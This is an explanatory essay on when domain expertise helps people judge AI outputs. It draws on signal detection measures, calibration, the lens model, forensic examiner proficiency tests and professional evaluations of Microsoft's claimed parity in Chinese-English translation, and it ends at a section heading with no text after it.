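# When domain expertise stops helping humans judge AI outputs

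## How an expert's advantage as a judge is defined and measured

A hospital uses software that analyses head CT scans, highlights regions that look like bleeding and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage. For one patient, the software reports no bleed. A senior radiologist must accept or overrule that finding, and either choice can harm the patient. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use a very similar case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to describe human oversight of AI, in which somebody monitors a system's output and intervenes when professional judgement, an established criterion or the law requires it.

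Expert oversight means that the person checking the work is trained in its field. Developers also hire specialists for red-teaming, which is probing a system for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and for reward labelling, in which people rate or rank a model's outputs and the developer trains a model on those ratings. Each of these roles relies on the assumption that someone who knows the field will judge AI work in it better than someone who does not. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but as Gaube and colleagues point out, an overseer can intervene only after recognising that intervention is needed.

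Testing the assumption requires two groups of judges, experts and novices. An expert is a person with recognised training or practice in the field of the work being judged. The criterion may be a licence in one study and a doctorate in another, so it needs to be stated each time. A novice is a judge without that training, such as a crowd worker, a general reader or a student. People who are skilled at a task are not always skilled at judging it. *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers* (Larson and Billeter, 2017) found that expertise as a performer can make a competition judge less accurate.

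### Correct, preferred, or made by a machine

Studies of how people judge AI output cover at least three different questions, and often mix them: whether the output is correct, whether people prefer it to an alternative, and whether a human or an AI made it.

Measuring correctness requires a gold standard, an answer key set independently of the judges being tested. For the head scan, surgery or a later scan might supply it. Forensic examiners have long taken tests of this kind, using samples whose origin the organisers know.

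Preferences have no answer key. If radiologists like a terse report and medical students like a chatty one, neither group is more accurate. A researcher can treat the experts' preferences as the standard, but then the experts are more accurate by definition.

The third question calls for a provenance judgement. The researcher knows who made each item, so the answer key is perfect, but it records only the source of each item and not its quality. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured how well participants could tell AI teammates from human ones. A high score on that task would not show whether the teammates' contributions were any good. Likewise, a radiologist who recognises the software's phrasing every time might still miss the bleed.

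Some cases don't fit neatly under any one of these questions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as the detection of errors, and counts unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. It notes that scoring the detection of unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Two overseers who choose different standards are in effect using different definitions of an error.

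### Discrimination

The percentage of verdicts that a judge gets right is a poor measure of skill, though it is easy to calculate when an answer key exists. If 80% of a system's answers are right, a judge who accepts every answer without reading it scores 80%.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, gets round this by counting two things separately. A hit is a wrong answer that the judge flags. A false alarm is a right answer that the judge flags. Discrimination, the ability to tell good outputs from bad, is then

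d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The picture behind the formula is of two overlapping bell curves. Every answer gives the judge some impression of wrongness, wrong answers give a stronger one on average, and the judge flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. The formula recovers the distance between the two peaks. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell wrong answers from right ones at all.

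A judge's threshold can change without changing the distance, d′. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of a judge with a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31%, and so a d′ of 2. A more reluctant judge, with rates of 69% and 7%, also has a d′ of 2. The two differ only in response bias, the general leaning towards yes or no. In 1949 the president of radiology's North American society reported that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds. Factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items late in a shift have usually changed their threshold too, so trying to improve their eyesight would not help.

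A test that ignores false alarms (correct statements flagged as errors) measures the wrong thing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on tests of AI-assisted work, warns that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, and recommends planting true but surprising statements beside the errors. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept the AI's advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can damage them when the person is more accurate.

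The expert advantage is how much better experts score than novices on the same items against the same gold standard, measured here as the expert's d′ minus the novice's. As an invented example of how it can shrink, suppose an expert and a novice each check the same 200 answers from a model, 40 of which are wrong. A more polished model then gives another 200 answers, again with 40 wrong.

| Model and judge | Wrong answers flagged (of 40) | Right answers flagged (of 160) | d′ | Verdicts correct | Wrong answers among those accepted |
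|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, expert | 30 | 16 | 1.96 | 87% | 6.5% |
| First model, novice | 16 | 32 | 0.59 | 72% | 15.8% |
| Polished model, expert | 12 | 16 | 0.76 | 78% | 16.3% |
| Polished model, novice | 10 | 24 | 0.36 | 73% | 18.1% |

The expert advantage falls from 1.37 with the first model to 0.40 with the polished one. The expert raises no more false alarms than before, so the work may feel much the same, but false acceptances (wrong outputs passed as good) rise from 10 to 28. A hospital or a software firm would care about the last column, which shows the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Without any checking, 20% of the answers are wrong. Expert checking lowers that share to 6.5% for the first model but only to 16.3% for the polished one, which is a small improvement for the cost of a specialist's salary.

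Percentage correct would have hidden some of this. The novice's score rises from 72% to 73% while the novice's discrimination drops by more than a third. The expert's 78% is now below the 80% that a judge could get by accepting every output.

The example also shows that such comparisons need a lot of data. With 40 wrong answers and one judge of each kind, the 95% margin of error on each gap is about ±0.7, so an observed advantage of 0.40 might be due to chance. In very small tests, a judge can catch every error, which gives a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction is to add half a case to each count. The formula also assumes two normal curves of equal width. If that assumption fails, d′ partly reflects the response bias it is meant to exclude.

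In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.13. They did not always act on the errors they caught. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 17% of the cases where it was right.

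### Confidence and agreement

Many studies report something other than discrimination, usually how sure the judges were or how far they agreed.

Calibration is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. A radiologist who says "90% sure" about 50 scans is well calibrated if about 45 of those verdicts are right, and overconfident if only 30 are. Good calibration does not guarantee discrimination. In the example above, a judge who said "80% likely to be right" of every answer would be perfectly calibrated, since 160 of the 200 are right, but would not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Calibration can also fail without any change in the judge. An expert who learned on the first model that about 94% of the answers they accept are right will be overconfident if they carry that belief over to the polished model, where the figure is about 84%.

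Agreement measures how closely judges' ratings match each other, regardless of whether the ratings are correct. For yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). For numerical scores, they often use the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or from noise.

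Suppose two experts check the polished model. Each flags 12 of the 40 wrong answers and 16 of the 160 right ones. They flag the same 12 wrong answers, and 13 of their false alarms coincide, so they agree on 194 of the 200 answers. Because both accept most answers, they would agree on about 152 by chance alone. That gives a kappa of 0.88, a high value, even though both experts accepted the same 28 wrong answers. High agreement can therefore reflect either excellent judgement or a shared blind spot. Low agreement is more informative, because opposite verdicts on the same answer cannot both be right.

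People with the same training are likely to share blind spots. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a paper in *Psychometrika*, observes that experts base their advice on correlated cues, and that the more their opinions correlate, the less information each additional expert adds. A second radiologist from the same school may therefore add much less information than people expect from a second opinion.

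### When training produces good judges

Psychologists disagreed for decades about how competent experts are. Decision researchers repeatedly found that experts were biased and inconsistent, while cognitive scientists repeatedly found that they far outperformed novices at nearly everything. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that both groups were right about the experts they studied, because decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology and cognitive scientists had mostly studied fields such as physics. In his theory, competence depends on domain knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics, and he thought researchers had neglected the last of these.

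Shanteau's review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Experts tend to do well when the things they judge don't change, the problems recur and they learn the outcomes. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be reliable at judging accounts receivable but much weaker at recognising signs of fraud.

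Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must offer valid cues, which are signs with a stable relation to the thing being judged. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

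Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. An early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid did not meet both. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease, so he got plenty of feedback but all of it was misleading.

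The typhoid doctor presumably felt sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein give a reason to discount such confidence. It often reflects how consistent the available information is, regardless of its quality. They also warn that professionals who are skilled at one task carry their confidence over to related tasks where they have no skill. Reading scans and checking software's reading of scans are related in this way.

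The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider, defines cues more precisely. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge cannot observe the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's illness, directly and must infer it through cues, as if through a lens. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is how strongly it is actually related to the criterion, and a utilisation, which is how strongly the judge relies on it. Accuracy, or achievement, is the correlation between judgement and criterion. In a classic 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, with a median achievement of 0.47.

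An equation splits achievement into parts:

rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the truth, Rₛ how consistently the judge uses them, and G how closely the judge's weighting of the cues matches the correct weighting. C covers whatever the judge gets right for reasons the listed cues do not capture. If C is zero, a good judge in a regular environment, with Rₑ at 0.8 and both Rₛ and G at 0.9, has an achievement of 0.65. If Rₑ falls to 0.3 and the judge stays the same, achievement drops to 0.24.

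### Why AI output could upset this

That last calculation is the main theoretical reason to expect problems when experts judge AI outputs. A surface cue is a visible feature, such as fluency or layout, that a judge uses as a sign of quality. Many surface cues were valid for human authors because they were hard to produce. Someone who could write a well-organised radiology report in the right vocabulary, for example, had usually been to medical school. A language model can produce both whether or not the content is right, so the cue may lose its validity while experts go on relying on it. There is already evidence of this for polish in research papers.

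A cue's validity can also reverse. Some of the signs that the neonatal nurses used were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who had worked only with adults would have done worse by trusting the adult signs than by ignoring them. In the equation, such a reversal makes G negative. *Represented but misread* (2026) found negative values of G when language models judged short chats. Most of the models with post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) weighted features of the text in the direction opposite to their validity, and G was between −0.49 and −0.61 for four of them. This shows that a judge can use informative cues backwards, though it is not evidence about people.

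Experts can be misled by their knowledge of what a competent report looks like, while novices who never learned this cannot. If expertise consisted only of recognizing such surface cues, experts would judge polished AI output no better than novices, and they would do worse wherever the cues were more common in bad output than in good.

Part of an expert's advantage comes from checking the substance directly. A radiologist can put the software's report aside and look at the scan, and a mathematician can rework a step of a proof. Such checks belong to C if the listed cues are all surface features. They work the same way whether a person or an AI produced the output. The theory therefore predicts that experts will keep their advantage where they can and do inspect the substance, and lose it where the substance is hard to reach or the queue is long and they judge by how the output reads.

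Experts might also learn new cues. Kahneman and Klein are fairly optimistic that people generally find simple, valid cues where they exist, given enough experience and rapid feedback. But checking AI output may not teach experts well. A radiologist may eventually learn what the surgeon found, but a specialist who rates answers for a training set may never learn which ratings were wrong, and a new model may behave differently before experts have become familiar with the old one. Experts may also get less practice at the underlying work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and raises the question of when that lawyer would lose the ability to sense a strategic omission.

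## Forensic examiners and forecasters: what proficiency and calibration tests found

Fingerprint examiners compare prints from crime scenes with suspects' prints, but they rarely learn whether their conclusions were right. Even a conviction doesn't confirm a match, since the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's testimony. Measuring examiners' accuracy therefore requires tests with known answers. Researchers have run such tests in several forensic fields, sometimes giving the same test to people with no training.

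### How a proficiency test works

The organisers first make items whose answers they know. For a fingerprint test, a volunteer touches an object, an assistant dusts and photographs the mark, and the organisers also take a clean print of the same finger. They then assemble pairs of prints, some from the same finger and some from different fingers. The different-finger pairs largely determine how hard the test is. Prints from two fingers picked at random usually look different, but a police database with millions of prints can contain one that looks nearly the same as the mark.

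Experts and novices judge the same kinds of fingerprint pairs without conferring. The organisers count both false matches, where a participant says prints from different fingers came from the same finger, and missed matches, where a participant says prints from the same finger came from different fingers. A false match can lead to an innocent person being convicted, and a missed match can let a guilty person go free.

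The organisers must also decide how to score "inconclusive". Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected to the scoring of a test in which 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers. The examiners wrongly attributed the samples to one writer 114 times (3.1%). Leaving the inconclusive answers out of the total raises the rate to 3.6%. The original tally also counted only definite verdicts as errors, so it did not count wrong answers of "probably the same writer".

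### Fingerprints

Tangen, Thompson and McCarthy (2011), in *Identifying Fingerprint Expertise*, tested 37 qualified examiners from five Australian police organisations and 37 undergraduates. Each person saw 36 simulated crime-scene prints. Twelve were paired with a print of the same finger, twelve with a lookalike from a search of the national database, and twelve with a random print from another finger. Participants could not answer "inconclusive".

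The examiners recognised 92% of the true matches. They declared a false match on 3 of 444 lookalike pairs (0.7%) and on none of the random pairs, while the students declared false matches on 55% of the lookalikes. The examiners' d′ for distinguishing true matches from lookalikes was about 3.9, which is very high. Corbett (2024) reports that later studies found that examiners consistently outperformed novices, even under constraints.

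*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) describes a much larger test, which had no novices but was closer to real work. In it, 169 practising examiners each examined about 100 pairs of fingerprints from a pool of 744. The different-finger pairs came from difficult searches of an FBI database covering more than 58 million people. The examiners made 6 false matches in 4,083 comparisons, or 0.1%. They missed 7.5% of the true matches, and 85% of them missed at least one.

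Examiners in this test could decline to reach a conclusion. On average they reached one on only 37% of the same-finger pairs, with individual rates ranging from 15% to 64%. Some of that caution was surely right, because many of the prints were poor. But an examiner who almost always answers "inconclusive" is little help, even if they make few errors. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (2025) notes that examiners still have few standardised criteria for deciding when to reach a conclusion. An examiner's decisions also vary from one occasion to the next. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months and found that they repeated roughly nine in ten of their matches and exclusions. Most of the changed answers became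 "inconclusive".

The 2011 results also show that examiners can miss the same match. On one distorted pair from the same finger, 15 of 18 examiners said the prints came from different fingers, and none recognised the match. If such errors were independent, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a same-finger pair about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85%. No two examiners made the same false match, however, so a second examiner working blind would probably have caught all six.

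Length of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones, with no significant change in accuracy.

### Faces

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested officers at the Sydney passport office, who compare faces all day and had on average more than eight years in the job. In the first test, 34 students walked up to the desks of 30 officers with either their own photograph or somebody else's. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Real impostors would probably have fooled the officers more often, since the researchers had to choose each false photograph from a small and varied group of students.

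The second test compared 27 officers with a novice group of 38 students on 84 pairs of photographs. The officers were no more accurate overall, although they took much longer. The officers had a small advantage in one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, they averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Years of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests.

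The same job now often involves software that searches a database and lists several faces that might belong to the applicant. An officer then makes the final decision. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015) found that untrained participants made errors on more than half of these decisions. Trained officers, who checked about 60 such lists a day, did no better. The paper estimates that human error at this step would halve the whole system's accuracy compared with the software's benchmark scores.

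Some people can become expert at matching faces. Forensic facial examiners, who prepare identifications for court, have much more training than passport officers and work more slowly. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared these examiners with four other groups and four algorithms on 20 very difficult pairs of photographs. One of the other groups was super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural ability to recognise faces but no professional training in it.

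Participants rated each pair on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". The researchers scored participants by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Judges | Number tested | AUC (median for people) |
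|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, trained for faster and less rigorous work | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Algorithms, from oldest (2015) to newest (2017) | 4 | 0.68, 0.76, 0.85, 0.96 |

The fingerprint examiners are a better comparison group than the students, who took the test in one sitting while everyone else had three months. The fingerprint examiners also had three months and were trained in forensics, though not in faces, and they scored lower than all three groups of face specialists. Those three groups did not differ significantly from each other, so talented people without training did about as well as trained specialists.

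Scores also varied widely within groups. Every specialist group included somebody who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included somebody with a perfect score. With only 20 pairs, some of that variation must be luck. Even so, hiring a facial examiner improves the odds of good judgement but doesn't guarantee it.

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a test modelled on the passport officers' work with software. Seven super-recognisers scored 76%, forensic examiners 69% and students 46%, with no significant difference between the first two groups. Some people therefore do have an advantage at the task the passport officers struggled with.

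Phillips and colleagues also tried combining judges. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the newest algorithm's gave a median AUC of 1.0, higher than averaging two examiners' ratings. This is probably because an examiner and an algorithm tend to share fewer mistakes than two examiners do.

### Do experts know when they are wrong?

In 2004 an FBI examiner wrongly declared with "100 percent certainty" that a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. The examiner had started with seven points on the crime-scene print and reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's.

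People in general are often overconfident. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right about 75% of the time when they say they are 90% sure, and wrong about 20% of the time when they say they are certain. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that people who know more are also better at judging how much they know, up to a point. Confidence matched accuracy best among people who got about 80% of the answers right. Overconfidence was worst on the hardest questions, and people were underconfident on very easy ones. Training in an unfamiliar task improved both accuracy and calibration. An expert can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary cases and badly overconfident on hard ones, without having become more boastful.

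*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident overall and more confident in their correct answers. But when they were wrong, they were at least as confident as the non-experts, so someone using confidence to spot errors would get no extra warning from an expert.

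Weather forecasters and physicians are the classic contrast in calibration. Murphy and Winkler reported in 1977 that when American forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained about 70% of the time. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians how likely it was that patients with a cough had pneumonia, and checked their estimates against X-rays. When physicians gave a probability of nearly 90%, only about one in five patients had pneumonia.

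Weather forecasters always learn the next day whether it rained. A physician may hear nothing more from a patient with a cough, who may get better at home whatever the diagnosis. *What do the experts know?* (Martire, Growns and Navarro, 2018) likewise cites a 1984 forecasting study as an exception to the usual poor calibration, in a setting where feedback was fast and accurate. But feedback may not explain all of the difference between forecasters and physicians. Pneumonia was rare among these patients, which makes high probabilities hard to get right, and physicians may state a high figure because missing a case is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

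Martire and colleagues tested how well people can judge how rare a handwriting feature is, such as a printed "z" made in two strokes. Courts increasingly want examiners to say this instead of simply declaring a match. The researchers obtained new estimates of how often 60 such features occur among American adults and tested people in the two weeks before the estimates became public. Eighteen court-practising examiners were off by 21 percentage points on average, which is better than the 26 points for 77 novices but still a large error for testimony that might send somebody to prison.

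That average combines two kinds of error. Some people's estimates were systematically off, for instance too high throughout. The paper calls this miscalibration, which here means a bias in estimated frequencies, not in stated confidence. Other people's estimates were right on average but erratic. One participant tracked the true frequencies well but gave widely scattered answers, and so had a much larger average error than another who knew less but answered near the middle for almost everything. Examiners made less of both kinds of error than novices, although outside the United States their advantage in calibration was modest.

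Averaging the examiners' answers cut the error to 16.8 points, below the best individual's 18.5. A statistical model that corrected for each person's bias and gave more weight to consistent people lowered it further, to 14.9 with examiners alone and 14.7 with the novices added.

Professional training may also teach caution. In the test that Kukucka criticised, the 63 examiners with at least two years' training did better than the 23 with less and gave more "probable" verdicts, according to Scientific American. The scoring ignored wrong "probable" verdicts, so this caution may account for some of their better score. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that facial examiners used the whole rating scale, while super-recognisers, who are about as accurate, mostly gave highly confident answers. In both groups, more confident people tended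 to be more accurate.

### The argument over testing

American courts admitted fingerprint evidence for about a century before anyone ran a large test of examiners' accuracy. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists advising Barack Obama, reviewed fingerprint analysis and six other forensic methods. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* argued that when a method depends on human judgement, researchers can establish that it works only by giving many examiners realistic problems with known answers and counting how often they are right. PCAST called these tests black-box studies because they measure examiners' answers without examining how they reach them.

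PCAST also wanted regular tests of each examiner, and it had several complaints about the existing ones. They were too easy, and the president of the leading American testing company had said publicly that "Easy tests are favored by the community." Examiners knew they were being tested, which changes how people behave. Volunteers were probably better than average. Performance on clean samples is also weak evidence of performance on messy ones, since an examiner who can analyse DNA from one person may be unable to untangle a mixture from several.

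These faults mostly make the examiners look more accurate than they are. They can also hide an expert advantage, because novices do well on easy items too. If Tangen and colleagues had used only random pairs, the students would have scored much closer to the professionals.

To address the second complaint, PCAST proposed slipping test samples into ordinary casework, much as American airport authorities send fake weapons through security. The Houston Forensic Science Center had already begun doing this for firearms examiners. PCAST thought it was too early to require blind testing everywhere, but it wanted juries to be told that announced tests probably overstate accuracy.

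Fingerprint analysis passed PCAST's review because two black-box studies supported it. PCAST found no adequate studies supporting bitemark, footwear or hair comparison. It found one for firearms analysis and wanted at least one more.

Prosecutors and forensic organisations objected. The NDAA (2016), which represents American district attorneys, said PCAST had wrongly classed these disciplines as metrology, the science of measurement, and had imposed its criteria unilaterally. The FBI (2016) said PCAST had invented its own standard, applied it inconsistently and never specified how many studies were enough. Others argued that training, certification and long experience could also establish a method's validity. A committee of fingerprint specialists worried that black-box studies would use up money needed for research into how examiners make decisions and how to replace subjective methods with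 objective ones.

In an addendum, PCAST (2017) agreed with the committee about methods that had already passed such tests, but did not change its position on the rest. None of the critics had named another way to show that a subjective method works. The Justice Department had first complained that PCAST ignored numerous relevant studies, but later said it had none to add. PCAST also cited a 2002 FBI study in which DNA tests showed that 11% of the hairs examiners had judged indistinguishable came from different people.

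The FBI was right that the number of studies required is a convention. PCAST has the better case on the main dispute, because the defenders of bitemark analysis also had certificates and experience. The field has since done more of what PCAST asked. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons, and the estimated false-match rates were 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (2025) finds significant progress in fingerprint examination, but notes that much of the newer research is on topics such as lifting prints and searching databases, which are less relevant to whether the human decision is valid.

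### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an organiser plants 30 errors in a reviewer's work and the reviewer catches all of them. The reviewer's true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and the items are independent, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − p)³⁰. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

A reviewer who misses nearly one error in ten would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. For larger tests, the miss rate that gives the same chance of a perfect score is roughly 3 divided by the number of items.

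| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 30 raises the bound from 9.5% to 14.9%.

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from the fingerprint studies about any one examiner. In the FBI-backed study of 2011, each examiner saw about 33 different-finger pairs. An examiner who made no false matches on these pairs could still have a true false-match rate of 8.7%. Pooling the answers of 169 people gives a much tighter estimate, but only of the group's average. Monson and colleagues found that a limited number of firearms examiners made most of the errors, so the average may not describe either the careful majority or the few examiners a court should worry about.

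Pooling examiners' answers can also mislead when they all judge the same prints. In an older British test, 130 experienced examiners compared the same pair, which included a print from a dimpled beer mug, and none made a false match. PCAST calculated that, even if all 130 had reached a conclusion, the true false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 44. But because the test used only one pair, it provides very little evidence about error rates on other prints.

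PCAST considered the upper bound of the error rate the right figure to give a jury. For false fingerprint matches, that upper bound was 1 in 306 in the FBI study and 1 in 18 in another laboratory's study, according to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*.

### Experience without feedback

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit once testified that the bureau made one error in every 11 million cases, a figure based on the only mistake the bureau knew of. Individual examiners can also be unaware of their errors. In the 2011 study, 65% said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded a match since their training, but 85% wrongly excluded at least one during the test. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners, whose estimates of false-match rates ranged from "impossible" to one in two. Most could not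 name a source for their estimate.

Casework does little to correct such beliefs. PCAST observed that even an examiner who remembered every print would not know which pairs really came from different people, because the right answer rarely becomes known. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition give reason to worry about this lack of feedback.

Fingerprint examiners get little feedback from casework, yet they far outperform students. Training plausibly explains this, because trainees can get feedback by practising on prints whose source the instructor knows. The passport officers had taken only a short module that told them to compare faces feature by feature. But none of these studies assigned people to training at random, so the fingerprint examiners may also have started with more aptitude, and aptitude alone can produce high accuracy, as the super-recognisers show. Further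 years on the job seem to add much less, since length of service did not predict accuracy for either the fingerprint examiners or the passport officers.

White and colleagues suggest that the passport officers failed to improve because they rarely found out which decisions were wrong, and may not have realised that the task was difficult. Training with feedback has produced modest gains elsewhere, but White and colleagues expected a larger and quicker benefit from selecting staff by test score. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%, and the passport office could not tell them apart by their years of service.

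## Professional translators and crowd workers judging machine translation

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft announced that their software translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Their paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to human and machine translations. The researchers hired bilingual crowd workers, who saw a Chinese sentence beside one English version and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The best version of the software averaged 69.0, the professional translation 68.5, and Google's public translator 54.1.

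The workers were careful. The researchers sometimes showed them a deliberately damaged sentence and discarded the scores of anyone who missed the damage, and the workers clearly saw that Google's output was worse. But a sentence has many acceptable translations, so these ratings, unlike fingerprint tests, had no answer key. "No significant difference" could mean that the two translations were equally good or that the workers could not tell them apart.

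### How professionals overturned the claim

Two groups of researchers soon asked professionals to judge Microsoft's published translations. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) had five people rank the professional translation, Microsoft's and Google's. The experts were two professional Chinese-to-English translators, and the novices were three bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualification. Hassan and colleagues had shown sentences in random order, but these raters read each story in order and could see the neighbouring sentences. They made 6,675 pairwise judgements on 49 stories.

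Half of the Chinese test sentences were originally written in English. The organisers of an earlier contest had translated them into Chinese, and Microsoft's software was translating them back. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Raters showed no significant preference between Microsoft's version and the professional's for the sentences that began in English, but they preferred the professional's for those first written in Chinese.

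The experts saw a larger difference between the human translation and Microsoft's than the novices did. Toral and colleagues scored the translations with TrueSkill, which turns wins and losses into scores. On the originally Chinese text, the experts' rankings gave the human translation 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant gap. The novices' rankings gave 1.32 and 0.94, which was not significant. The experts' scores for the three translations were more spread out overall, but the human lead was also larger as a share of the range from best to worst, at 18% for the experts and 11% for the novices. There were only five raters, so some of this may be individual taste. Native language may matter too, since one expert was a native English speaker and all the novices were native Chinese speakers.

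*Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) used only professional translators with at least three years' experience. Four judged the accuracy of the English translations against the Chinese originals, and four others judged fluency from the English alone. All eight rated both isolated sentences and whole articles.

| What the professionals judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
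|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences (208 ratings) | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Accuracy, whole articles (200 ratings) | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Fluency, single sentences (208 ratings) | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Fluency, whole articles (200 ratings) | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

Professional translators judging the accuracy of single sentences did no better than Microsoft's crowd workers at finding a difference between the human and machine translations. They slightly preferred the machine translations, but not significantly. When they judged whole articles, they significantly preferred the human translations. In one article, the human translator called an app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the software gave it three names, including "Twitter Move Car". Training does not help translators notice this kind of inconsistency when they can see only one sentence.

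In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) combined and extended the two studies and found that the human translations contained significantly fewer errors. This finding supports the professionals' judgments with evidence other than their preferences.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

When raters give a translation one overall score, each must decide how much a wrong name matters compared with a clumsy phrase. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that came out of European research projects, raters instead mark every error in the text and label its type and severity. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set out in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment (usually a sentence)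 too garbled to analyse adds 25 points, and a lower total means a better translation.

Microsoft's software once wrote that a "2016 Python Cultural Festival" in Hong Kong "is held" at Victoria Park "from 12 to 14 July". A rater might mark it like this:

| Marked words | What is wrong | Type and severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Python" | The Chinese names the Ullam festival | Mistranslation, major | 5 |
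| "July" | The Chinese gives no month | Addition, major | 5 |
| "is held" | The professional wrote "will be held" | Grammar, minor | 1 |

The total is 11. The sentence reads smoothly, so someone who skimmed it without checking the Chinese might give it a decent score. A rater with the whole article would also see that the software had called the same event the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" one sentence earlier.

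### What crowd workers missed
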